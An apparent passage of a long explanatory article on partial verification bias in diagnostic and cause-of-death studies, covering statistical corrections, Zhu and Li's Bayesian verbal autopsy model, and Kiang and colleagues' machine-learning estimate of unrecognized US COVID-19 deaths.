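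The same thing happens with real patients. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), a tutorial first published in a journal in 2022, uses records of 2,688 people who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them had an angiogram to verify the result. Of the 1,265 people with a negative scan, 44 had an angiogram, and 5 of those had diseased arteries. At that rate, about 144 of the 1,265 would have diseased arteries.

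| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Verified patients only | 97.5% | 14.4% |
| Begg and Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| Multiple imputation | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| Model in which the disease itself can affect verification | 71.2% | 64.4% |

Multiple imputation fills in each missing answer many times with plausible values, calculates the accuracy each time and averages the results. It makes the same missing-at-random assumption as the Begg and Greenes method, and here it gives nearly the same result. The 95% interval for the Begg and Greenes corrected sensitivity runs from 68% to 93%. The interval for the raw sensitivity is much narrower, from 95% to almost 100%, and excludes every corrected figure in the table.

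The last method does not need the missing-at-random assumption, but it assumes a particular mathematical form for how the disease affects verification. When Arifin and Yusof also accounted for patients' age, its estimate of sensitivity stayed at 71%, with an interval from 51% to 89%.

Alonzo recommends a "doubly robust" method for tests that give a score instead of a yes or no. It combines a model of who gets verified with a model of who has the disease, and its estimates are sound in large samples if either model is right. It still assumes that the recorded information accounts for who was selected for verification.

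### Which scores survive which selection

Corbin and colleagues simulated 10,000 records with two numerical signs and a yes-or-no outcome that depended on both. They gave the model the true formula linking signs to outcome, so any change in its scores came from the choice of test records. They used five rules to determine which outcomes were visible. The first rule made a random half of the outcomes visible and left every score unchanged. The table gives the scores under the other four.

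The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged records that are true cases.

| Which records had a visible outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUC | Model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly hard ones | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Look correct |
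| Mostly easy ones | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | Look correct |
| All non-cases, half the cases | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 | Look too high |
| All cases, half the non-cases | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 | Look too low |

When signs determine which records staff verify, verified records with the same signs still contain the right share of cases, so a model's probabilities look correct. But the mix of hard and easy records changes. Hard records are those whose signs put the probability of being a case near 50%, and a model makes more mistakes on them. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC measured on verified records therefore differ from their values on all records.

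When the chance of verification depends only on the outcome, sensitivity and specificity measured on the verified records remain accurate. The verified cases are a random sample of all cases, so the model flags about the same share of them, and the same reasoning applies to non-cases. The model's predicted probabilities look wrong, however, because the verified records contain too many or too few cases.

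In the malaria example, unlike in the simulation, the positive predictive value was the same with or without correction, with 80% of flagged deaths due to malaria. Staff in that example treated all flagged deaths alike, whereas in the simulation the chance of verification also varied among flagged records. De Groot and colleagues similarly note that predictive values stay correct if verification depends only on the test result, but not if doctors also use other information to decide which patients to verify.

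When staff choose which records to verify by the signs recorded, a model that is calibrated on the verified records is also calibrated on all records only if it uses every sign that guided the choice. In the district where staff verified deaths by age alone, a model that ignored age would give everyone a 28% chance of having died of the disease. It would look calibrated on the verified deaths, although the true share among all deaths was 40%. When signs and outcome both affect which records are verified, any of these scores can mislead.

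Tests of programs that read verbal autopsies can be affected by the same kind of selection. Wen and colleagues left out deaths on which the physicians initially disagreed, so their comparison resembles the simulation with mostly easy records. A service that sends only puzzling interviews to physicians would instead make its program look worse than it is.

Weighting restored the correct value of every score in all five simulations. But Corbin and colleagues knew each record's chance of verification because they had set it. In the last two simulations that chance depended on the outcome, so a real health service could not work it out from its records alone.

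### When the model decides what gets verified

A model can also bias its own evaluation by influencing which records get verified. Corbin and colleagues trained three models to predict whether a blood test (hematocrit, troponin I or sodium) would come back abnormal, using records from hospitals and clinics linked to Stanford University. They trained each model on 40,000 tests from 2015 to 2018 and evaluated it on 10,000 from 2020. They then simulated an alert that advised doctors to skip a test whenever the model predicted the result with high confidence.

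A skipped test has no result, so the remaining results came mostly from patients with uncertain predictions. The AUC on these patients was up to 20% lower than the true AUC, although the models had not changed. A hospital that saw such a drop might switch off a model that was working as intended.

Corbin and colleagues suggest withholding the alert at random in a small share of cases, such as 5%, and giving each of those tests a weight of 20. In their simulations this recovered the true AUC, though the estimates became less stable as the share shrank. Their method discards the results of tests that doctors order despite an alert, because the doctors' reasons may not appear in the records. A surveillance service could have the same problem if physicians stopped reviewing the interviews that a program classified with confidence.

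### Two methods of verification in one test

Sometimes researchers verify everyone, but use different methods for different patients. In a study of a quick test for elbow fractures, staff planned to X-ray patients who tested positive and telephone the others 7 to 10 days later, but they also X-rayed 181 patients who tested negative. De Groot and colleagues used these 181 patients to recalculate the share of patients with a negative result who had no fracture. It was lower than the study had reported, and fell below the target of 97%.

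The same error can occur when verifying causes of death, for example if a service takes tissue samples from people who die in hospital but has physicians read interviews about people who die at home. A program might then seem more accurate for one group than the other only because the two methods find different causes. De Groot and colleagues advise reporting accuracy separately for each method.

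### What reporting guidelines require

Two recent guidelines cover medical AI, and neither has an item that names partial verification. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) sets out what authors should report about a diagnostic test that uses AI. Under its checklist, authors have to explain how they handled missing data on the reference standard (the method of verification), draw a diagram of how participants moved through the study, and tabulate the model's results against the true answers.

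A reader could use this information to correct the accuracy, but only if the diagram gives the number of unverified patients separately for positive and negative results. The checklist doesn't explicitly state that requirement.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps reviewers judge prediction models in healthcare. Its 34 questions include whether the choice of participants produced a representative dataset, whether researchers assessed outcomes in a similar way for everyone, and whether they handled missing data appropriately. A reviewer who thinks of an unverified patient as missing data will catch the problem. But if researchers left out unverified patients without reporting it, a reviewer may not realise anyone is missing.

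Reviewers sometimes look for this problem. *Management of suspicious nodules in lung cancer screening* rated 25 studies with QUADAS-3, a tool released in February 2026 for judging studies of diagnostic accuracy. The review found a high risk of bias in how 6 of them had established who had the disease, often because the method of verification depended on the test result or the scan. According to the University of Bristol, the tool also has reviewers draw a flow diagram for every study, which makes unverified patients harder to overlook.

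The problem persists in breast cancer screening, where women with a normal mammogram do not usually have a biopsy. Researchers can find the missed cancers by looking the women up in a cancer registry later. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations and pooled the rates at which screening found cancers and recalled women for further tests. Neither rate shows how many cancers the screening missed.

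De Groot and colleagues recommend correcting for partial verification even when few patients are unverified, because a small group can still differ sharply from the rest. They also ask researchers to report how many patients were unverified and how those patients differed from the verified ones in every observed characteristic. A surveillance service that interviews families can report this for deaths, because it records the age, place and symptoms of people whose cause of death nobody verified.

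## First approach: model what decided which deaths were verified

The first approach uses interview data on unverified deaths to correct the estimate. If the analyst accounts for everything that influenced which deaths staff verified, the verified deaths of a given kind can represent the unverified deaths of the same kind.

Zhu and Li make the strongest case for this approach. They designed a model to count deaths from a new disease during an outbreak. The usual programs are of little use at that point, because physicians do not yet know the symptoms and no large collection of verified deaths exists. But staff can verify some of the current deaths, so the model learns from the same population whose deaths it has to count. It needs no verification beyond what the service already does, and it gives an estimate for each age group and month.

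### The assumption and its diagram

The model divides deaths into strata by sex, age group and month. It assumes that causes are missing at random among deaths in the same stratum with the same symptoms. This assumption can hold if staff prefer to verify deaths of young people, deaths in October or deaths with a fever, but not if they prefer to verify COVID-19 deaths for a reason that isn't recorded in the data.

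Zhu and Li draw the assumption as a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. Arrows run from the stratum to the cause of death, the symptoms and verification. Arrows also run from the cause to the symptoms and from the symptoms to verification, but none runs directly from the cause to verification. COVID-19 can still affect which deaths are verified by causing a fever that attracts the staff's attention, but this is not a problem because the fever is recorded.

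Zhu and Li draw the arrow from cause to symptoms, a convention in verbal autopsy research for which they cite King and Lu. They treat age and sex as influences on the cause, since old age, for example, raises the risk of dying of COVID-19. Most verbal autopsy programs instead handle age and sex like symptoms. *Bayesian analysis of verbal autopsy data using factor models* (2024) lets the links between symptoms vary with age and sex. But according to Zhu and Li, its model still treats age and sex as consequences of the cause and aims to estimate one cause fraction for the whole population.

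The direction of the causal arrow between causes of death and symptoms determines what unverified deaths can contribute. If causes produce symptoms, the pattern of symptoms among all deaths depends on the mix of causes, so even a death with no verified cause gives some information about that mix.

### Why verification needs no equation

The model contains no formula for the chance that staff verify a death. To see why it can do without one, let π be the disease's cause fraction in a stratum. The probability of everything on file about an unverified death in that stratum is

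[π × P(symptoms | disease) + (1 − π) × P(symptoms | other cause)] × P(not verified | symptoms)

The sum in brackets covers the two possibilities, that the person died of the disease or of something else. If the assumption holds, the last factor is the same in both cases. It does not involve π, so it does not affect which value of π fits the records best, and the analyst can drop it.

If verification also depended on the cause, the last factor would differ between disease deaths and other deaths. It would have to stay inside the brackets, and dropping it would bias π.

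### How unverified deaths enter the estimate

Suppose 200 people in one stratum died, half of them with a fever. Staff verify 80 of the deaths with fever and 20 of those without.

| | Fever | No fever | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Verified | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Of those, due to the disease | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Unverified | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Of those, probably due to the disease | 15 | 20 | 35 |
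| Total due to the disease | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The disease caused 65% of the verified deaths. Of the people with verified deaths, 92% of those who died of the disease had a fever, as did 57% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an unverified person died of the disease is 75% with a fever and 25% without one. This gives 15 probable disease deaths among the unverified people with a fever and 20 among those without. Adding the 65 verified disease deaths makes 100 out of 200, or 50%.

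The calculation then repeats with the new totals. The cause fraction is now 50%, and fever was present in 75% of disease deaths and 25% of the others. These numbers give the unverified deaths the same probabilities as before, so the estimate has settled at 50%.

King and Lu's equation would fail here, as it did when staff chose deaths by age, because it relies on the fever rates among verified deaths. The repeated calculation avoids this by re-estimating the fever rates from all 200 deaths.

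With a single symptom, an ordinary classifier would also reach 50%, by learning the 75% and 25% from the verified deaths and averaging them over everyone. Zhu and Li accept that this is valid under their assumption but object that it ignores the information about symptoms in the unverified deaths. With 14 symptoms and few verified deaths, the unverified ones help show which symptoms tend to occur together. The benefit depends on the model of the symptoms being roughly right. If the model is poor, a large number of unverified deaths can move the estimate further from the truth.

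### Symptom profiles

Many verbal autopsy programs treat symptoms as independent once the cause is fixed, which makes them overconfident. Suppose loss of smell occurs in 40% of COVID-19 deaths and 5% of other deaths, and people who lose either smell or taste always lose both. Learning that someone lost their sense of smell should multiply the odds of COVID-19 by eight, and learning that they also lost their sense of taste should not change the odds further. A program that assumes independence multiplies the odds by eight twice. If the odds started even, it would report a probability of 98% instead of 89%.

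Zhu and Li's model instead divides the deaths from each cause among ten hidden profiles. A profile is a typical combination of symptoms, such as one in which loss of smell and loss of taste are both likely. Nobody labels the deaths by profile. The program infers the profiles from symptoms that occur together. Within a profile the symptoms are independent, and the probability of a whole set of symptoms is

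P(symptoms | cause, stratum) = sum over profiles of (weight of the profile in the stratum × P(symptoms | profile))

With one profile per cause, the model would make the same independence assumption as InSilicoVA. Zhu and Li report that using more than ten profiles hardly changed their estimates.

The weights vary between strata, but the profiles stay the same. This is a compromise, because a disease can look different in different people. In the Brazilian data, for example, fever became less common among COVID-19 deaths with age and as 2021 went on. But separate profiles for each stratum would require too many estimates. The model has 280 symptom probabilities, for 14 symptoms, ten profiles and two causes (COVID-19 or not), and estimating them separately in 160 strata would raise that to 44,800.

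The profiles the model found make medical sense. Two of those for COVID-19 combined shortness of breath, respiratory discomfort and low blood oxygen. One also had a high probability of fever and cough, and carried much more weight among men under 60. The other more often included a risk factor and carried more weight among people over 60.

### Sharing information between ages and months

Small strata are a problem for any method that adjusts for many things at once, because a few verified deaths leave the cause fraction very uncertain. But neighbouring months and age groups probably have similar cause fractions, so the model can use their data too.

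It does this through its priors, which are assumptions about likely values before the program reads the data. The model writes each stratum's cause fraction as a sum on the scale of log odds:

log odds = overall level + effect of sex + effect of month + effect of age group + deviation for this stratum

Zhu and Li compared three priors for the month and age effects, along with two simpler models that do not use the sum.

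| Model | Cause fractions | What strata share |
|---|---|---|
| Unstratified | One for all deaths | Everything |
| Unstructured | A separate one for each stratum | Nothing |
| Fixed effects | The sum above | Only the sum itself |
| Independent random effects | The sum above | Month and age effects move towards their average |
| Random walk | The sum above | Each month or age effect moves towards the one before it |

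According to Zhu and Li, verbal autopsy researchers normally use the unstratified model for a whole population and the unstructured one for several groups.

The two random-effects versions use weak priors that allow the odds to differ by a factor of two in either direction. Zhu and Li found that other weak priors gave similar results, but they warn that a careless choice of prior can cause too much or too little smoothing. Too much would flatten a sudden wave of deaths, which is what a surveillance service most needs to see.

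To fit the model, a program starts from rough guesses and repeats a cycle thousands of times. In each cycle, it draws a cause for each unverified death, using probabilities from Bayes' rule as in the fever example, while verified deaths keep their known cause. It then assigns every death to a profile and updates the cause fractions, profiles and weights. On the Brazilian data, Zhu and Li ran 8,000 cycles and discarded the first 3,000. The estimate is the average over the remaining cycles, and the spread across them shows how uncertain it is.

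### The simulation

Zhu and Li first tested the models on 50 simulated datasets. Each dataset had 16,000 deaths, 100 for every combination of two sexes, ten months and eight age groups. Each death had ten symptoms. They chose verification rates to imitate a service that gives priority to the youngest and oldest people and has more time in quiet months.

| Approximate share verified | First and last month | Eight months between |
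|---|---|---|
| Under 40 and over 80 | 85% | 60% |
| Ages 40 to 80 | 40% | 20% |

Symptoms also had a small effect on verification. In one of the two versions of the simulation, the cause of death did too, which broke the assumption.

When the assumption held, the unstructured model had less bias than the unstratified one. The three models that shared information had much less bias than either and performed about equally well. Zhu and Li plot the bias without listing the values. The scale runs from about 15 percentage points too low to 5 points too high, so ignoring the selection could produce a large error.

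They also tested a model stratified only by month, which treated age and sex as symptoms. Its monthly estimates were more biased than those of the full model. Treating age as a symptom was therefore not enough, because the symptoms of a disease also change with age.

The ranking of the models was similar when the assumption failed, which is evidence that the approach can be useful even if the assumption does not hold exactly.

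But the violation was moderate. The odds of verification for a disease death were between 0.45 and 1 times those for another death, with the value drawn at random for each dataset. The verification ratio, which compares probabilities instead of odds, was even closer to 1. When the odds were 0.45 times as high, this ratio was about 0.52 in the strata where staff verified the fewest deaths and 0.87 where they verified the most. By the odds rule, a true cause fraction of 50% would then appear as 34% in the first strata and 47% in the second. The ratio could be much further from 1 for a disease that families hide or that staff have orders to investigate.

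The simulation also favoured the model because Zhu and Li generated the symptoms from ten hidden profiles per cause, the same structure they then fitted, and made the cause fractions follow smooth trends over months and ages. Real deaths may not follow either pattern, so a test on real records was necessary.

### The Brazilian deaths

The real records describe 411,491 people in Brazil who died between January and October 2021 with severe respiratory illness and suspected COVID-19. Each record has a final cause of death and 14 yes-or-no indicators, including fever, cough, sore throat, fatigue, low blood oxygen, loss of smell, contact with animals and having any risk factor. COVID-19's share of the deaths rose from January to April and then fell.

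Zhu and Li drew 100 datasets from these records. Each contained half the deaths in every stratum, about 206,000 in total, and had the same share of COVID-19 deaths as the full data. They then hid the cause of many deaths using the simulation's verification rule and compared each model's estimate with the known answer.

The bias was largest in a model that ignored how verification changed from month to month, whose estimates fell as much as roughly 20 points below the truth on the plot. The verification rule would be expected to produce underestimates, because staff in this imaginary service verified the most deaths in January and October, when COVID-19 caused a smaller share of deaths than at the April peak. Strata for age and sex again improved the monthly estimates.

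Both the published text and Zhu and Li's preprint name the unstructured model as the worst, which is probably a slip for "unstratified". The stated reason is that the model did not account for verification changing over time, but the unstructured model has a separate cause fraction for every month. The plot includes both models, and its caption refers to a "population-level model" alongside four stratified ones.

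Sharing information helped most where it should, in strata with few deaths and more than half of them unverified. Zhu and Li measured this with a score that takes into account both the error of an estimate and its stated uncertainty:

score = average distance of the model's draws from the truth − ½ × average distance between two draws

Lower scores are better. If a model gives a single number with complete certainty, its score is the size of its error. A model whose draws are spread around the truth gets some credit for expressing uncertainty, but its score rises again if the draws are spread too widely.

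In the Brazilian study, every death already had a known cause, and Zhu and Li chose which causes to hide. Their rule used only month, age and symptoms, all of which were in the model, so the missing-at-random assumption was true by design. The study shows that the model can handle real patterns of symptoms, which are messier than simulated ones. It doesn't show whether staff in a real service choose which deaths to verify based only on recorded information.

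The records may also differ from those of a verbal autopsy service. Zhu and Li do not name the system that collected them, but the indicators match fields on the form for SIVEP-Gripe, Brazil's national register of severe respiratory illness. According to *Demographic and epidemiological characteristics of pregnant and postpartum women who died*, hospitals and clinics must report to it every hospital case and every death from severe respiratory infection, in or out of hospital. If this was the source, health workers recorded most of the symptoms while the patient was alive. A relative interviewed weeks after a death at home may remember symptoms less accurately.

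Those forms had gaps too. *Completeness of notifications of severe acute respiratory syndrome at the national level* (Ribas, Custódio and colleagues, 2022) covers 1.19 million cases reported to the register in 2020. Staff had filled in the field for fever in 85% of cases, but the field for fatigue in only 43% and the field for loss of smell in only 42%. In one region of the state of Minas Gerais, staff had filled in all three in more than 90% of cases. Zhu and Li used deaths from 2021, by which time the forms may have been more complete.

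Besides its assumption about verification, the model treats missing symptoms as missing at random, as other verbal autopsy programs do. This second assumption fails if, for example, doctors record loss of smell mainly when they already suspect COVID-19.

### What to record, and how much to include

Zhu and Li argue that a service can make their main assumption plausible by choosing deaths for verification according to a written protocol, because the analyst can then include in the model every factor the protocol uses. This is the best answer to the complaint that nobody can check the assumption. Health services can often do this because they choose the deaths themselves.

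A protocol does not fully determine which deaths are verified, because some families refuse, some burials happen before staff can verify the death, and physicians sometimes request tests on a hunch. A service should also record each death that staff tried and failed to verify, with the reason. Other useful details are the place of death, the distance to the clinic, the time between the death and the first report, and who selected the case. The month or region can serve as a proxy for an unrecorded influence only to the extent that the influence varies over time or between places.

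Zhu and Li recommend including more factors when in doubt, but each one multiplies the number of strata. Sex, ten months and eight age groups already make 160. Adding ten districts and place of death (home or hospital) would make 3,200. The 16,000 deaths in each simulated dataset would then average five per stratum, and where staff verified 20% of deaths, a typical stratum would have one verified death. Many would have none, so the overlap condition would fail in practice, and the estimates for those strata would come almost entirely from the priors.

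Shared priors only partly solve this problem. Zhu and Li's model applies them to the cause fractions, but estimates each stratum's profile weights without using data from neighbouring strata. Zhu and Li acknowledge this limitation and suggest sharing the weights too. Their model also separates only one disease from all other causes, because the Brazilian form contains little information for telling those other causes apart. Counting ten causes at once would require many more verified deaths.

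An analyst can use fewer strata by stratifying only by factors related to both verification and the cause of death, such as age and place of death. For example, if staff verify fewer deaths one week because a physician is on holiday, that week needs no separate stratum unless the mix of diseases also changed.

### Tests that are themselves selectively missing

Zhu and Li left out laboratory test results because most were missing, even though a positive PCR test is stronger evidence of COVID-19 than any symptom. They warn that analysts should generally not treat missing results as missing at random. Doctors tend to order a test when they suspect the disease, so people with a result differ from people without one even when their recorded symptoms are the same.

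An earlier study of Brazilian deaths shows how much can depend on this. In *Imputation method to reduce undetected severe acute respiratory infection cases*, De Oliveira, Ganem and colleagues (2020) used 84,449 deaths from severe respiratory infection. A PCR test had found a virus in 54% of them, and in 95% of those it was the COVID-19 virus. The researchers treated the results for the other 46% as missing and filled them in from age, symptoms, other illnesses and ventilator use. They concluded that COVID-19 had caused 95% of all the deaths.

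More than half of the "missing" deaths did have a test result. In 21,770 cases, or 26% of all deaths, the test had found no virus. Some of these results were surely wrong, and de Oliveira and colleagues did not know which viruses the laboratories had looked for. But the method could only attribute a death to COVID-19 or another virus, never to a bacterial infection or heart failure, because every death it learned from had tested positive for a virus. If all the negative results were right, and 95% of the remaining missing deaths were due to COVID-19, the disease would account for about 70% of all deaths instead of 95%.

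The check by De Oliveira and colleagues could not reveal the problem. They hid 30% of the known results at random and found that the method had a sensitivity of 99% and that 99% of the deaths it attributed to COVID-19 were correct. Attributing every death to COVID-19 would have given a sensitivity of 100% and been correct for 95% of deaths. The hidden results also all came from people with a positive test, so the check gave no information about people who had tested negative or had never been tested.

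A service can avoid part of this by recording a negative result, a pending result and the absence of a test as three different things. An analyst can then include whether anyone ordered a test as a separate indicator, but its meaning changes when testing does. A missing test may mean that COVID-19 seemed unlikely if kits were plentiful that month, but it is weak evidence of what the doctor suspected if they were scarce. Adjusting for this requires a count of the tests done in each place and month. SIVEP-Gripe has no standard measure of that kind, according to *Seasonal dynamics and burden of respiratory syncytial virus, influenza, and COVID-19*, a study of the register's cases from 2019 to 2023. The study therefore counted only laboratory-confirmed infections and did not adjust for how much each place tested.

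## Second approach: train where nearly everyone was tested

Selective testing is much less of a problem in a hospital that tests everyone it admits. The second approach is to train a model on deaths in such a hospital, then use it to estimate causes of death in places where fewer people were tested.

Kiang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this approach in *Applying machine learning to identify unrecognized COVID-19 deaths* (Science Advances). American hospitals tested most of their patients during the pandemic, so a hospital death certificate is usually based on a test result, whether or not it mentions COVID-19. People who died at home often had no test. According to Newsday, home tests were often hard to get early in the pandemic. Some coroners, the local officials who investigate deaths in parts of the country, said that families had pressed them to leave COVID-19 off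 the certificate.

This kind of pressure depends on the true cause of death, so adjusting for age, month and symptoms could not remove the bias it creates. Kiang and colleagues avoid the problem by not training on those certificates, so they don't need to know who got a test at home or why.

### How the model works

The study covers adults aged 25 or over who died of natural causes between March 2020 and December 2021. Of these, 1,878,456 died as hospital inpatients, and about 31% of those were COVID-19 deaths. Kiang and colleagues trained the model on these inpatient deaths and applied it to the other 3,850,161 deaths, which happened in homes, hospices, emergency departments and elsewhere.

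*A Novel Machine Learning Approach to Identify COVID-19 Deaths Among Excess Deaths* (Kiang and Stokes, 2024) describes the predictors in an earlier design. These include the information on the death certificate and the county's population, health services and system for investigating deaths, as well as monthly trends in the county's reported COVID-19 deaths and excess deaths. The trends help because a pneumonia death is more likely to be an unrecognized COVID-19 death when the disease is killing many people nearby. The place of death cannot help in the same way because every training record comes from a hospital.

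Kiang and colleagues compared 16 models. For inpatient deaths, they report an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.85.

### Where the missing deaths were

Kiang and colleagues estimate that 995,787 people in the study died of COVID-19, while death certificates listed it for 840,251. The 155,536 unrecognized deaths equal 19% of the official count. According to CIDRAP's *Early official COVID death tolls may have undercounted by 19%*, about 111,000 of them happened at home, where the estimate is 160% above the official figure. Hospices account for about 17,000, emergency departments and outpatient clinics for 15,000, and unclassified places for 9,000. That leaves fewer than 3,000 for everywhere else, which would include nursing homes, many of which tested all their residents.

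The results for each group are ratios of estimated to reported COVID-19 deaths, so the national figure is 1.19.

| Group | Estimated deaths for each reported death |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.31 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.19 |
| White | 1.15 |
| Did not finish high school | 1.29 |
| High school diploma | 1.18 |
| Some college | 1.15 |
| Poorest fifth of counties | 1.34 |

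The ratio was highest in the South, at 1.67 in Alabama, 1.51 in Oklahoma and 1.47 in South Carolina. The estimate was 31% above the official count in the region that includes Texas and Oklahoma, and 26% above it in the Middle Atlantic states. Undercounting was worst in the first wave, when the monthly ratio peaked at 1.49, compared with 1.19 in the second.

A group's ratio rises if certifiers miss more of its deaths outside hospital, but also if a larger share of its deaths happen there. Kiang and colleagues accept the hospital count as it stands, so its ratio is 1 by assumption. From their totals, certificates listed COVID-19 for roughly 582,000 inpatients and 258,000 people who died elsewhere. The estimate for deaths elsewhere is about 414,000, a ratio of 1.6. Weighting each ratio by its share of reported deaths gives an overall ratio of 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 1.6, or 1.19.

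The estimate depends on two assumptions, which Kiang and colleagues call "empirically untestable". The first is that hospital certificates are free of error. The second, called transport, is that what the model learned from hospital deaths also holds for deaths elsewhere.

### Are the hospital labels right?

In *Bring Out Your Dead*, an article for the American Council on Science and Health, Dinerstein objects that a positive test shows infection, not the cause of death. Junior doctors with little training in the task often fill in death certificates. He cites a comparison with autopsies in which 30% of certificates failed to list the underlying cause of death, even though more experienced doctors had completed them.

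Audits in several countries support his doubts. *Post-pandemic mortality patterns and COVID-19 burden considering multiple death causes* (Riedmann, Levitt and colleagues, 2026) cites a Greek review in which only 65% of hospital deaths listed as COVID-19 were caused by the disease or related to it. In a Swedish audit, death certificates gave COVID-19 as the underlying cause of 799 deaths, but reviewers of the clinical records agreed in only 213 cases. Riedmann and colleagues add that this overcounting apparently grew with the Omicron variants, which reached the United States only in the last weeks of the period that Kiang and colleagues studied.

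*COVID-19 Death Determination Methods, Minnesota, USA, 2020–2022* (Fess, Fell and colleagues, 2024) gave a more favourable result. It compared death certificates with the state's own investigations of 14,004 deaths. The certificates captured 96% of the deaths that investigators confirmed. Investigators ruled out COVID-19 for about 1% of hospital deaths, against nearly 5% of those in nursing homes and other shared housing. However, the investigations were not fully independent of the certificates, because a positive test and a mention of COVID-19 on the certificate were normally enough for confirmation. Investigators would therefore rarely have caught a patient who died with the virus but not from it.

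Hospitals can also miss cases. *Measuring misclassification of Covid-19 as garbage codes* describes a review of 1,365 deaths in Brazilian health facilities recorded with vague causes, such as unspecified pneumonia or sepsis. Physicians who read the charts found COVID-19 in 17% of those under 60 and 26% of those 60 and older. Missed cases like these would make the model's probabilities too low.

Local habit also affects how death certificates are worded. *Unrecognised COVID-19 deaths in central Europe* (Fihel, Janicka and colleagues, 2024) reports that 21% of the certificates mentioning COVID-19 in Lithuania listed it only as a contributing condition, compared with 0.3% in Poland. The official American total used by Kiang and colleagues counts every death whose certificate mentions COVID-19, which removes this difference but makes the definition broad.

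Errors in the hospital labels would affect the estimated total more than the ratio of 1.19. The model in effect estimates how many deaths outside hospitals a hospital would have attributed to COVID-19. If hospitals and other certifiers both listed the disease too readily, the official count and the estimate would be too high by similar proportions. The ratio would change if only hospitals did so.

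### Do hospital patterns hold at home?

The transport assumption is more important. It requires that two deaths with the same recorded details have the same chance of being due to COVID-19, whether the person died in a hospital or at home. Overlap fails completely here, because the training data contain no deaths outside hospital. Dinerstein says that Kiang and colleagues themselves name this assumption as the greatest potential source of bias. He would have liked the caveat to appear in the main presentation of the results instead of mostly in the supplement.

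His own objection is that people who die outside hospital often have lower incomes, less education and poorer access to care, which could change both how they die and what their certificates show. If the model's error is larger for people who rarely reach a hospital, that error could account for some of the estimated gap between rich and poor counties.

Suppose that, among people with the same details on file, the odds of dying in hospital rather than elsewhere were 1.5 times as high for COVID-19 deaths as for other deaths. By the odds rule, the model's odds of COVID-19 for deaths elsewhere would then be 1.5 times too high, and a death that it gave a 40% probability would really have a probability of 31%. Applying the same correction to the overall share of 11% gives about 7%, or 286,000 COVID-19 deaths outside hospital. Correcting each death separately would give somewhat more. Since certificates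 already listed about 258,000, most of the estimated unrecognized deaths could disappear. If the odds of dying in hospital were instead 1.5 times as high for the other deaths, the same calculation would give about 588,000 and roughly double the number of unrecognized deaths.

Evidence from California suggests some upward bias is likely. Chen, Stokes and colleagues (2022), in *Excess natural-cause deaths in California by cause and setting*, compared deaths in the first year of the pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. There were 3,652 fewer cancer deaths than expected in hospitals and 5,536 more than expected elsewhere. Some people who would normally have died of cancer in hospital probably stayed at home. Such shifts raise COVID-19's share of hospital deaths and lower its share of deaths elsewhere, even among people with similar records.

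But the same data are also the best argument for the approach. Chen and colleagues found 23,409 excess deaths outside hospital from natural causes other than COVID-19. Inside hospitals, where testing was routine, there were 7,894 fewer such deaths than expected. Even if all of those 7,894 people had died at home instead, about two-thirds of the excess outside hospital would remain unexplained.

The timing also points to the virus. Excess deaths outside hospital from other natural causes rose and fell with reported COVID-19 deaths, and the correlation was strongest, at 0.73, with the COVID-19 deaths reported a week later. Missed infections could produce this pattern, since doctors recognize the disease more readily once a wave is under way. If delayed care had been the main cause, the extra deaths should have peaked during or after the wave. Deaths attributed to cancer and Alzheimer's disease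 also rose quickly, though interrupted treatment for these diseases would normally kill slowly.

In Boston University's *New Estimates of Uncounted COVID-19 Deaths Reveal Critical Gaps*, Stokes, the senior researcher on the 2026 study, argues that near-universal testing made the hospital classifications more likely to be accurate and gave the team a strong foundation for training. This argument answers the objection about labels better than the one about transport.

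Kiang and colleagues also point out that the unrecognized deaths peaked in the same months as the reported ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2024 design used a county's reported COVID-19 deaths as a predictor. Such a model will tend to find more unrecognized deaths in months when reported deaths are high, whether or not the transport assumption holds.

Their sensitivity analyses, which repeat the estimate with changes to the method, gave ratios from 1.17 to 1.44, or about 143,000 to 370,000 unrecognized deaths. The 95% interval for the main estimate of all COVID-19 deaths is far narrower, at 990,313 to 1,001,363, and cannot reflect much uncertainty about either assumption. The range from the sensitivity analyses is therefore a better guide to how uncertain the total is.

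### A check on the arithmetic

The error rates for inpatients do not necessarily apply to the other deaths. A model with a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.85 would flag about 35% of inpatient deaths (0.79 × 31% + 0.15 × 69%), a modest overcount of the true 31%.

COVID-19 is rarer outside hospital, so false alarms matter more. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of non-cases there too, it would flag about 578,000 of the 3,850,161 deaths even if none were due to COVID-19. The published estimate for these deaths is only about 414,000, or 11%. If that 11% were the share of deaths the model flagged, correcting it with the inpatient error rates, as the third approach does, would give minus 7%.

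The estimate therefore cannot be a count of deaths flagged with those error rates. The model may have a lower false-alarm rate outside hospital. If 11% is the true share and sensitivity is still 0.79, that rate would have to be about 2.5%. A lower rate is plausible because a hospital patient who died of pneumonia is hard to tell from a COVID-19 patient, while someone who died of cancer in a hospice is easier to tell apart.

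The other possibility is to estimate the total by adding predicted probabilities instead of counting flagged deaths. If 100 deaths each have a 5% probability of being due to COVID-19, the probabilities add up to five deaths, but a model that flags only deaths more likely than not to be due to COVID-19 would flag none. The sum is right for inpatients if the model is calibrated for them, but it is right for other deaths only if that calibration carries over, which is the transport assumption again.

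So the check shows that a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.85, measured on inpatients, do not establish how accurate the count is for everyone else, but it does not show that 155,536 is wrong.

### Excess deaths as an outside check

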